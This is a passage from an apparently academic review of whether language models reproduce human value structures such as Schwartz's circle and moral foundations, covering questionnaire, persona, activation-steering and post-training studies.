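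The circle found within individuals could still come from word meaning. Someone who wants to be rich may give a similar answer about being powerful because the two questions seem alike. Coelho and colleagues found a broadly similar arrangement within individuals who judged only the meaning of values. To show that the values conflict, researchers would need to watch people choose when pursuing one value means sacrificing another.

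### Who answers the questionnaires

Most of the people in these studies could read, and many were students, teachers or members of online panels. Representative surveys in Europe and South Africa reached a wider range of people, but national results can hide a different pattern among people with little schooling. The finding about personality and education is a good reason to analyze this group separately.

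Evidence from small-scale societies and from people without schooling appears scarce. The MFQ-2 project included no small-scale societies, and the anthropological records that Curry and colleagues used can't show how individuals' values are related. The PVQ's success with young Ugandan girls is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the PVQ would work with adults who never went to school.

This gap weakens claims about all humans more than it weakens the inheritance explanation. Language models learn from text, and the people who wrote it were literate too. If school and the media teach people to contrast freedom with obedience, or success with kindness, those contrasts could appear throughout the training data even if they aren't universal.

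### What a system could learn from text alone

If much of the value structure comes from word meaning, a system trained on text could learn the structure without acquiring human motives. It would need to learn, for example, that sentences about wealth are more similar to sentences about status than to sentences about forgiveness. The embeddings in Pellert and colleagues' study reproduced much of Schwartz's circle from such similarities.

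A language model's answers to a value questionnaire are hard to interpret. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models can identify from the wording of established questionnaire items what the items are meant to measure, so consistent answers don't necessarily reflect a stable disposition.

Text also contains information about people beyond similarities in wording. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations among people's attitudes on a wide range of topics. A model can thus learn which opinions tend to go together in a society, even on subjects that have little in common.

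Human motives may still be the original source of the structure. If people who seek wealth usually also seek power, writers will often mention the two together, and a model will learn the connection from their writing. But finding Schwartz's circle in a model would then add little independent evidence for his theory. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) similarly argues that the wording of survey items contains useful information about how the items are related, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as evidence from respondents.

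Word meaning also explains little about priorities. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* claims only that meaning predicts how answers are related, not how high they are. A model could learn from word meanings that benevolence belongs near universalism and far from power, but it would need something else to rate benevolence above power.

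## Whether language models reproduce these structures

Researchers need respondents who answer differently to find a value structure, but a language model that answers a questionnaire once is a single respondent. Asking it again may not help, because a model gives nearly the same answers every time when its temperature, which controls how random its output is, is set to zero.

Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a respondent, and each option answers a different question.

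| What varies | What a value circle would show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, with one model answering as many characters | The model has learned how values go together in people | Descriptions of the characters that already mention values |
| Situations or repeated runs, with one model answering as itself | The values the model expresses shift together | The wording of the prompts |
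| Models, each answering as itself | Models that favour one value also favour its neighbours | Shared training data and methods |
| Directions inside one network, with one direction for each value | The network represents neighbouring values similarly | Neighbouring values coming up in similar texts |

Comparing different models is the closest equivalent to surveying different people. Most of the evidence instead comes from models simulating people, which can show what a model has learned about human values but not whether its own values have the same structure.

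### Simulated people

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each model answered all 57 items in a single session, so earlier answers could influence later ones. The basic prompt asked how much each described person "is like you". Four other prompts told the model to answer as someone with a particular name; someone with a particular age, gender, job and hobby; a character the model had invented; or someone who cared about one value. They called this last kind of prompt a value anchor, and one example described a person who is "obeying all rules and laws".

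The team collected 300 sets of answers for each prompt and drew a map of the nineteen values. They then rotated it to fit the human map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups and measured the remaining misfit, which is zero for a perfect match. The table summarizes the results across the six models and two temperatures.

| Prompt | Lowest misfit | Median | Highest misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | .42 | .69 | .92 |
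| Name | .12 | .38 | .71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | .15 | .42 | .75 |
| Invented character | .22 | .35 | .58 |
| Value anchor | .10 | .14 | .23 |

With the basic prompt, the models' answers either barely varied or were inconsistent across questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent value priorities. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

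Value anchors worked much better because a model told to care about one value also gave high ratings to that value's neighbours and low ratings to values on the opposite side of the circle. For most of the models, the ratings rose and fell smoothly around the circle.

Such a wave is enough to produce Schwartz's circle. Suppose a model answering as someone at angle *a* rates a value at angle *θ* in proportion to cos(*θ* − *a*). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is

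$$r = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos(\theta_1 - a)\cos(\theta_2 - a)}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(\theta - a)} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = \cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

This is the ideal circle, so the wave and the circle are really one finding.

The calculation also shows that the shape depends on which characters the researchers choose. If they used only characters anchored on the personal and social sides of the circle, the same model would produce a straight line. A circle among simulated people is therefore not evidence of whether the human structure is round or flattened.

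Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the method to seven models, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. They used ten prompts, one for each of Schwartz's original values. For power, they asked the model to imagine being a person who values "social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources". Each model then answered the 40-item PVQ 100 times per prompt.

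All seven models produced a circle. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human map, they scored between 71 and 88, depending on the model and how the team weighted the prompts. The average was 79 when the team weighted all prompts equally, and 83 when it weighted them by the estimated share of people who put each value first. In the second case, answers given without a value prompt represented the 53% of people who have no dominant value.

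### How much the prompts supply

A model that followed the value prompts literally would raise the value in the prompt and leave the other nine unchanged. With equal numbers of answers for each prompt, every pair of values would then correlate at −1/9, or −.11, whether they were neighbours or opposites, so the values would not form a circle. To produce a circle, the power prompt must also raise achievement and lower universalism. The prompt mentions neither, so those effects come from what the model has learned.

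The prompts still help a good deal to produce the circle. They make the simulated people differ in their values, and some of the prompts' descriptions overlap, such as those for benevolence and universalism, which both mention people's welfare. The descriptions also come from Schwartz's work, so a model trained on texts about his theory could reproduce the circle from those texts.

Yehudai and colleagues tested the effect of the descriptions by giving some models only the names of the values. They measured how often the models agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality. With full descriptions, openness to change conflicted with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicted with self-transcendence. With names alone, this pattern appeared only partly.

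Another result suggests that the prompts don't supply all of the structure. In Rozen and colleagues' study, prompts that gave only a title and surname produced a misfit of .12 for one of the Gemma models, almost as low as with value anchors. But Gemini Pro's misfit with the same kind of prompt was at least .57, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the value prompt with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in, then asked models about behaviour such as giving to charity. They checked whether the links between values and behaviour resembled those found in people. For the larger GPT-OSS model, the match was about as good with the completed questionnaire (.68) as with the usual value prompt (.66). For Flan-T5, an older model, it fell from .62 with the value prompt to .18 with the questionnaire. Some models can therefore infer much of a person's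 likely behaviour from questionnaire answers, without a description of the value behind them.

The human benchmarks for these behaviour tests vary in quality. The match was closest for a game in which players choose whether to keep money or give it away, but the human results for that game come from only 46 business students.

### Characters in changing conversations

A less leading approach is to have models simulate characters without telling them what the characters value. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) used 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real-world personas, and gave each one the PVQ after conversations on different topics. A related project, the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, ranks models partly by how well their simulated populations fit Schwartz's theory.

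The leaderboard's maps are an easy test because, like Bilsky and Janik's, they start from the theoretical order of the values. Its factor models are a stricter test. For each conversation, the leaderboard fits one model for each of the four higher-order values and averages the results. On the Flowers Team page, the average CFI for Gemma 2 9B ranges from .47 to .91. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, it was between .24 and .44 in three conversations.

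The low averages probably reflect factor models that had no valid solution. After one conversation, the Llama model's CFI averaged .24, and its SRMR and RMSEA both averaged .77. A factor model that ran properly is very unlikely to have an SRMR that high. The averages are consistent with three of the four factor models failing and receiving the worst possible scores, while the fourth fitted well, with a CFI of about .97.

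If so, the simulated characters' answers fit the theory well in some cases, but in others a factor model couldn't handle them. These failures don't necessarily mean that the language model had learned a different value structure, because answers that hardly vary can also cause them.

### Different situations and different models

Researchers can also vary the situation while a model answers as itself. *Do LLMs Have Values?* placed each survey question in 625 situations, one for each combination of four features that had five settings each. Such data could show whether situations that increase a model's expressed concern for power also reduce its expressed benevolence.

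The scoring would complicate such an analysis. The study used questions from the World Values Survey, which was not designed around Schwartz's values, and a single answer could count towards one value and against another. When an answer counts towards tradition and against self-direction, for example, the two scores will tend to correlate negatively even if the model's answers have no such structure.

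For variation among language models themselves, the most relevant results come from *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025). It identified five factors in values expressed by language models and correlated them with Schwartz's values. One factor, called Risk-Taking, had this pattern:

| Schwartz value | Correlation with Risk-Taking |
|---|---|
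| Self-direction | .60 |
| Stimulation | .58 |
| Hedonism | .49 |
| Tradition | −.57 |
| Conformity | −.72 |
| Security | −.78 |

This closely matches Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. The opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence was weaker. A factor called Social Responsibility correlated at .65 with benevolence and −.35 with power, but was unrelated to achievement (.01).

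The result is encouraging for the theory, but language models, unlike survey respondents, are not independent of one another. Many share training data, and some are versions of the same pretrained model. A single difference in training could also produce most of the pattern in the table. If some developers train their models to be more cautious, those models would score high on security and conformity and low on stimulation, whatever else they had learned about human values.

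### Ranking statements against one another

Questionnaires let respondents rate every value highly. To prevent this, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements by priority into categories of fixed size, with only eight statements in the top category and eight in the bottom one. The statements covered Schwartz's nineteen values, and the team also labelled them with moral foundations and the kinds of cooperation in Curry's theory.

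The team analysed the results with Q methodology, which reverses the usual factor analysis. Instead of correlating questions across people, it correlates people across statements, so each factor is a viewpoint that several people share. The 35 people had three:

- "Empathic Protection", the main viewpoint of 22 people
- "Civic Decency", the main viewpoint of eight
- "Liberty & Accountability", the main viewpoint of five

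Each of these factors is a ranking of all 140 statements, which come from every region of Schwartz's circle. The factors therefore don't correspond to single regions, though their labels loosely suggest self-transcendence, conservation and openness to change. People could fall into three kinds whether or not values form a circle, so the study can't confirm or refute Schwartz's structure.

Zheng and colleagues also compared models with people by positioning each statement twice, once by how the three human viewpoints rank it and once by how a model's rankings of it vary over ten runs. The distances between statements in the two arrangements were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from −.04 to .18.

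This is weaker evidence against a human-like structure than it seems, because the human positions come from real disagreements among people, while a model's positions come from differences between its repeated answers to the same prompt. If a model has one settled ranking, those differences may be mostly noise. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same ranking every time, which left no variation to analyse.

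The rankings may also be unreliable. When the team reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only .10 at a temperature of zero and .30 at a higher temperature. Some models may not be able to rank 140 statements consistently in one answer. A better comparison would have each model sort a shorter list many times, playing a different character each time, so that both sets of positions reflected differences between viewpoints.

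### Which values models confuse

If a model has learned something like Schwartz's circle, it should mistake a value for its neighbour more often than for its opposite. Researchers can test this without simulated respondents. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* by asking models to name the value that each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed most clearly, with 100 texts for each of the ten values. The main analysis covered 20 models that reliably gave usable answers.

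The models chose the correct value 68% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89% of the time. The table shows where the 6,153 wrong answers fell. The chance figures account for each model's tendency to overuse certain values.

| Value chosen by mistake | Share of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two neighbours | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| One of the six values in between | 42.7% | 64.8% |
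| The opposite value | 6.4% | 10.8% |

Errors therefore fell on neighbouring values about twice as often as expected. Some crossed the boundaries between higher-order values, as we would expect if the values form a circle. For example, models mistook security for power more than four times as often as expected by chance. These values are neighbours, even though security belongs to conservation and power to self-enhancement.

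Many of the models' errors went mostly in one direction. For example, the models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Schwartz's circle can't fully explain these errors, because the distance between two values on it is the same in both directions. Chetvergov and colleagues suggest that models reduce concern for everyone to care for particular people.

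People also found the texts hard to classify, and two independent annotators chose the same value only 62% of the time. The eight most robust confusions all remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts for which both annotators agreed with the reference label, so bad labels are unlikely to explain them. However, the researchers had selected texts on which two AI models already agreed, so the texts are not a random sample of everyday writing.

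The study measures whether models can recognize values, which they could do without expressing those values themselves. Its results fit the earlier evidence that word meaning accounts for much of Schwartz's circle, and they extend that evidence from questionnaire items to descriptions of situations.

### Directions inside a network

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for Schwartz's circle in a model's internal calculations. They generated answers to 26,334 real user queries related to values, first without instructions and then with instructions to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed that value.

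Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. For each value, Han and colleagues averaged the activations for answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that did not, which gave them a direction in the network associated with that value. They did this separately for answers with and without value instructions, then split each pair of directions into a shared axis and an axis along which they differed.

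In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. If the axes had been unrelated, two dimensions would have captured about 22%, because the variance would be spread evenly over nine dimensions. The axes also formed groups that resembled Schwartz's four higher-order values. These groups matched his circle with an R² of about .6 to .7, and the positions of the ten separate values also matched it better than chance.

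The axes on which prompted and unprompted answers differed did not form a circle. This suggests the structure doesn't come only from telling a model what to value, although the shared axes still partly reflect the prompted answers.

The directions also affect what the model writes. Adding a direction to the model's activations raised the matching PVQ score on the six-point scale by an average of 1.9 points if the direction came from unprompted answers, and by 2.4 points if it came from prompted answers. Directions extracted from English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In a separate benchmark, pushing the model towards benevolence reduced its power-seeking and pushing it towards power increased it, so the two values oppose each other in the model's choices as well as in its representations.

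The similarity between neighbouring directions is the strongest evidence that a model has learned something like Schwartz's structure, but it could still come from similar subject matter. Answers that express benevolence and answers that express universalism both tend to discuss helping people, which would make their activations alike. The model may therefore have learned the structure from the topics that people write about together rather than from human motives.

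### Tests of moral foundations

Structural tests appear to be much rarer for moral foundations, where studies usually report average scores. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) shows why averages are not enough. In its data from 1,282 Norwegians, the foundations formed two clear groups. Care and fairness correlated at .61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the groups were only .08 to .37.

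The researchers could not check whether the six language models they tested had the same pattern. Each model answered every question in a new conversation, so its answer about care could not depend on its answer about fairness. They tried to create artificial respondents by drawing random answers from the probabilities the model gave for each question. Because each answer was drawn independently, the correlations between answers shrank towards zero, as expected.

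Steering the models internally didn't reveal separate foundations either. When Andersen and Dichas pushed Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. This looks as if the binding foundations move together. But pushing the opposite way also raised all three scores, and both pushes lowered care and fairness, so the intervention may mainly have made the answers more alike. Each steering direction also came from only one pair of sentences, which is a weak basis for conclusions about the foundations.

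Other studies have also concentrated on average scores:

- *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) scored early models on the MFQ-1.
- *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, repeating it 100 times per language for each model.
- *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compared average MFQ-1 profiles with and without assigned characters.

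Some of this research could help test structure. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 50 sets of MFQ-2 answers for each combination of model and culture. Repeated answers to one prompt may differ only by chance, so it would be more useful to have a language model answer the whole questionnaire as several hundred characters, whose descriptions leave out their morality. Researchers could then compare how well two-, five- and six-factor models fit the answers.

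Even a good match would need careful interpretation, because human samples differ so much. A model that reproduced the American separation between individualizing and binding foundations would not match the single cluster that Atari and colleagues found in most other countries.

None of these studies tests measurement invariance between models and people, for either moral foundations or Schwartz's values. Without it, a difference in average scores is hard to interpret. Gemma 4's higher score on care (33.0, against 26.7 for the Norwegians) doesn't establish that the model gives care more weight. Reversing the numbers on the answer scale, without changing the questions, roughly halved the model's overall distance from the Norwegian average. An effect that large makes it unlikely that the model and people have equal intercepts.

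Averages that resemble human ones can be just as misleading. Three of the six models failed a check of whether they were responding to the questions' content, but their average scores were close to the human ones because they gave middling answers throughout. Another model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check about 30% of the time when the scale was reversed. When told to answer as a typical Norwegian, it passed about 98% of the time.

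## What a shared human structure could explain about similar models

The inheritance explanation of why language models express similar values is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People everywhere share a value structure.
2. The text that developers use for training contains that structure.
3. Models learn the structure from the text.
4. Therefore, models from different developers express similar values.

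### The three premises

The first premise is only partly true. The contrast between personal and social values appears almost everywhere, but the second contrast in the Schwartz circle is weaker in less developed countries, and researchers still dispute the number of moral foundations. The premise is also stronger than it needs to be, since only the people who write the text models are trained on have to share a structure.

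The evidence for the second premise is indirect. Much of the Schwartz circle follows from word meanings, which any large collection of text would contain. But researchers showed this with questionnaire items, not with the documents developers train models on. A direct test would be to score a large sample of those documents for each value and check whether documents that express power also tend to express achievement and lack universalism.

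The third premise has better support. Models reproduce Schwartz's circle of values when they play characters with different values, and they confuse a value with its neighbours on the circle more often than with its opposites. But these results reflect knowledge about people, which may not carry over to how models answer as themselves.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because models with the same structure can still have different priorities, just as people can.

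### Why a shared circle leaves the top value open

A set of value scores fits the circle perfectly if it follows this formula:

$$\text{score} = m + s \cdot \cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

Here *m* is the average score, *s* is how strongly the person or model prefers some values to others, *θ* is the angle of the value on the circle, and *φ* is the peak angle, where the score is highest. The circle fixes only *θ* for each value. *m*, *s* and *φ* can differ for every person and model.

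The table shows two invented profiles on a six-point scale, one peaking at benevolence and the other at power. Both have an average of 4 and a strength of 1, and the ten values are evenly spaced.

| Value | Angle | Peak at benevolence | Peak at power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0° | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Universalism | 36° | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Self-direction | 72° | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Stimulation | 108° | 3.7 | 3.7 |
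| Hedonism | 144° | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Achievement | 180° | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Power | 216° | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Security | 252° | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Conformity | 288° | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Tradition | 324° | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Both profiles fit the circle equally well, but they correlate at −.81. If the values are evenly spaced, the correlation between two profiles that fit perfectly is the cosine of the angle between their peaks, so it can be anything from −1 to 1.

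The two profiles do share their trade-offs. Universalism and power are opposite each other on the circle, and their scores add up to 8 in both columns, as do the scores for benevolence and achievement. If a model's average score stays the same, it can give more weight to power only by giving less to universalism, whichever value it scores highest. A shared circle therefore predicts which values a model will trade against each other, but not which one it will put first.

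The circle becomes useful once something else has fixed the peak, because the formula then reduces ten scores to three numbers. Two models that both rank universalism first should also both rank power last, and that second match needs no separate explanation. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models gave high scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire to self-direction, universalism and benevolence, which are next to each other on the circle. They gave low scores to power and achievement, as expected if their peak is near universalism. But they also gave low scores to tradition, which is only 72 degrees from universalism in the table and should be slightly above average, so something other than the circle must be lowering it.

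### What each candidate structure predicts

| Structure | What models should do if they inherited it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Four higher-order values | Trade openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence | Which side of each opposition a model favours |
| Ten or nineteen separate values | Raise a value's nearest neighbours along with it, with the effect fading around the circle | Where the peak is |
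| Five or six moral foundations | Change on one foundation without changing equally on the others | How high each foundation scores |
| Individualizing and binding groups | Raise or lower the foundations within each group together | Which group scores higher |

Predictions based on the higher-order values are the safest because the oppositions between those values have the best human evidence. These values could also hint at whose writing a model learned from. In cultures where Schwartz's circle of values is flattened, people who value independence also tend to value power. If prompts that made a model more independent also made it more power-seeking, its value structure would resemble the flattened one.

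Predictions based on the ten or nineteen values are more detailed but hard to test. The exact order of neighbouring values differs so much between human samples that a model with two neighbours reversed would still match some samples.

Moral foundations theory predicts the least about a model's scores. It doesn't predict conflict between any two foundations, and it predicts that some foundations will fall out of use in some cultures. Models that all scored high on care and low on purity would be compatible with it, as would models with the reverse pattern. Its best prediction comes from the distinction between equality and the other foundations, which held up well in human data. A model that inherited this distinction could rate preventing suffering as very important and equal incomes as unimportant.

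The individualizing and binding moral foundations form separate groups in too few countries to make a good case that models would inherit this separation from humanity as a whole. If models showed it too, it would more likely be because their training text came largely from those countries or because their developers had trained it into them.

### How similar the models' scores are

The largest comparison is in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which asked 23 closed and 83 open models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 situations. It reports about 31.8 million queries. One pass through all the questions would take about 16 million, so the models presumably went through them twice.

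The closed models it lists were on average 0.98 away from the human average across the ten value scores, and the open models were 0.75 away. The typical distance between people was 0.53. About 92% of the gap between models and people came from a difference in average scores rather than in spread. If models had simply absorbed average human priorities, they should be near the middle of the human range.

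The researchers assigned the survey questions to Schwartz values in advance, so their results can't be used to test whether the values form Schwartz's circle. The assignment also affects which values rank first. Stimulation ranked first for most of the closed models listed, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while achievement or self-direction ranked first for most of the open ones. But every change reported in two models' stimulation scores is a multiple of .125, which suggests that only a handful of questions count towards stimulation and may have put it first.

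The models in *Knowing But Not Doing* peaked elsewhere, near universalism. The choice of models could explain some of the difference, but the same model can have different priorities on different tests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with how likely they were to give various replies to real users' queries. Earlier work with human raters had linked each reply to particular values. Two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, but the longer version correlated at only .31 with the replies. In all eight models, power scored relatively higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism scored lower.

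*Knowing But Not Doing* found much the same thing. Its models' questionnaire scores correlated at .32 with the values they chose in 3,000 dilemmas, compared with .41 for people. Yet the dilemma choices of every pair of models correlated at .99 or higher, so each model's choices matched other models' choices much more closely than its own questionnaire scores. A common set of priorities should show up in both tests, so some of the similarity probably comes from models reacting alike to a particular kind of test.

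*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models understate how much people's moral foundations vary. Six open models from American, European and Chinese developers answered the MFQ-2 as if they were people from 19 countries. Human averages varied considerably between countries, especially for loyalty, authority and purity, but the answers of the two models whose results the paper plots varied less.

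The six models did not all behave this way. Mistral 7B gave significantly different answers for different countries on only two of the 36 items, Llama 3.1 8B on 21, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 34. A significant difference can still be small or go in the wrong direction, but Qwen clearly did not give every country the same answers. The paper also wrongly lists liberty as one of the MFQ-2's six foundations, so its results for individual foundations warrant some caution.

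Flattening also doesn't imply that models resemble each other, since a model could give the same answers for Egypt and Belgium and still disagree with every other model. Mistral 7B's average distance from the human scores was more than four times that of Qwen 2.5 7B (3.49 against 0.82), so the two can't have had similar scores.

### What could fix the peak

If models do share a peak, it could have at least three causes. One is that people in most countries rank values in a similar order on average, as Schwartz and Bardi found, so text from almost anywhere might favour the same values. *Knowing But Not Doing* offers some support, because its models ranked values in much the same order as its 47 human participants. The larger study's finding that models are far from the human average counts against this explanation.

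Every developer's training text could also be skewed in the same way. People who publish online differ from the general population, and they may write more about helping others than about wanting power over them. To test this, researchers would have to measure the values expressed in the text.

The remaining possibility is post-training, which turns a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) into an assistant. The model usually learns first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to produce answers like those that people or other models ranked higher (preference optimization). Developers who all want a helpful and harmless assistant may push their models towards the same values.

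These explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | Human averages fix the peak | Skewed text fixes the peak | Post-training fixes the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models from different developers | Same peak, near the human average | Same peak if their texts are skewed alike | No common peak |
| One base model with different post-training data | Same peak | Same peak | Different peaks |
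| Different base models with the same post-training data | Same peak before and after | Any earlier differences remain | Peaks move together |
| Models trained mainly on different languages | Same peak | Different peaks | Same peak if post-training is the same |

More than one explanation could be true. Text might give a base model a weak peak, for instance, which post-training then moves or strengthens.

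### Before and after post-training

Base models are hard to survey because they tend to continue a text rather than answer it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) always began with supervised fine-tuning, partly because their models had to learn to reply with the number of an answer option. If a base model's questionnaire scores differ from those of its post-trained version, some of the difference may arise only because the base model didn't understand the task.

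*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* partly avoids this problem by also measuring the probability a model assigns to whole replies. It compared four base models with their post-trained versions. The ten value scores changed in similar ways across the four pairs, with an average cosine similarity of .78, where 1 means the scores changed in the same proportions. This is good evidence that post-training shifts different models' value scores in a common direction.

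On the questionnaires, scores for prosocial values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in the replies they rose in seven and fell in five. Within each pair, the changes on the two tests were almost unrelated (an average cosine of −.10). So post-training seems to make models describe themselves as kind more reliably than it makes their replies kinder.

In other comparisons, post-training did not move models in a common direction. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, it moved Qwen almost straight towards the human average but moved earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to let people follow their own preferences, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more inclined to follow the norms.

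These results don't rule out a common peak, because two models that start on opposite sides of it have to move in opposite directions to reach it. To see whether models converge, researchers need to measure how far apart the models are before and after post-training, not only which way each one moves.

Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied. Ziaei (2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies*) gave models short descriptions of thousands of real respondents from twelve countries and had the models answer six World Values Survey questions as each person. The spread of answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22 times the human spread. It fell to 0.59 times after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages barely changed it. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

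Some of the base model's extra variety was probably noise, since its average error was larger than the fine-tuned version's. But its answers were also closer overall to the human distribution than any other tested model's. Lower variety would make agreement between models easier to notice, because each model would give a narrower range of answers, but it would not by itself give them the same most common answer.

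Stronger evidence comes from experiments that control the post-training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets and asked them about contested topics. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by .38. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions and answers, it rose by only .01, and the model became more supportive of immigration. A small Qwen model trained on WildChat also gave a high proportion of neutral answers. The Llama model's shift depended on the dataset, and WildChat moved both models toward neutral answers, as the post-training explanation predicts.

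Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. If so, developers who train on one another's outputs could spread the same values without intending to. Preference optimization changed the models' positions much less than fine-tuning did, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values.

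Liu and colleagues went further and controlled the exact share of training examples that followed each of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, on survey questions the two groups usually answered differently. Across versions of one Llama base model, agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. Whatever leaning the base model had from pretraining was evidently not hard to override.

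The models also exaggerated the majority view in their data. If 70% of the examples followed one group, the model gave that group's answer to more than 70% of the same questions, not counting answers that matched neither group. This could make models more alike than the data behind them. Suppose one developer's examples favour kindness over ambition 65% of the time and another's 80% of the time. If training pushes both models towards always favouring kindness, the models will differ much less than the examples did. The exaggeration was weaker when models reasoned before answering, so this effect may be smaller in models that routinely reason first.

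Liu and colleagues also used the fine-tuned Llama models as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The students picked up the teachers' preferences even though the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions.

This evidence shows that post-training can set a model's priorities, but not that it is why commercial models agree. The experiments measured opinions on particular issues rather than Schwartz values, and they used small models and often deliberately one-sided data. Christian and colleagues also found that differences from pretraining remain in reward models after identical post-training. Most plausibly, pretraining supplies the trade-offs and some initial leaning, while post-training strongly affects which values come first.

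None of these studies compares models trained mainly on different languages, which would be the best way to separate the effect of human averages from that of skewed text. DeepSeek and Kimi K2, both from Chinese developers, have the same top two values as GPT-3.5 in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, but most of the prompts were in English, and the models may have learned from much of the same English text. Asking one model the same questions in several languages doesn't solve the problem, because its training stays the same. Researchers would need to pretrain similar models on one language each, such as Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, and compare their priorities, then give them all equivalent post-training and compare them again.
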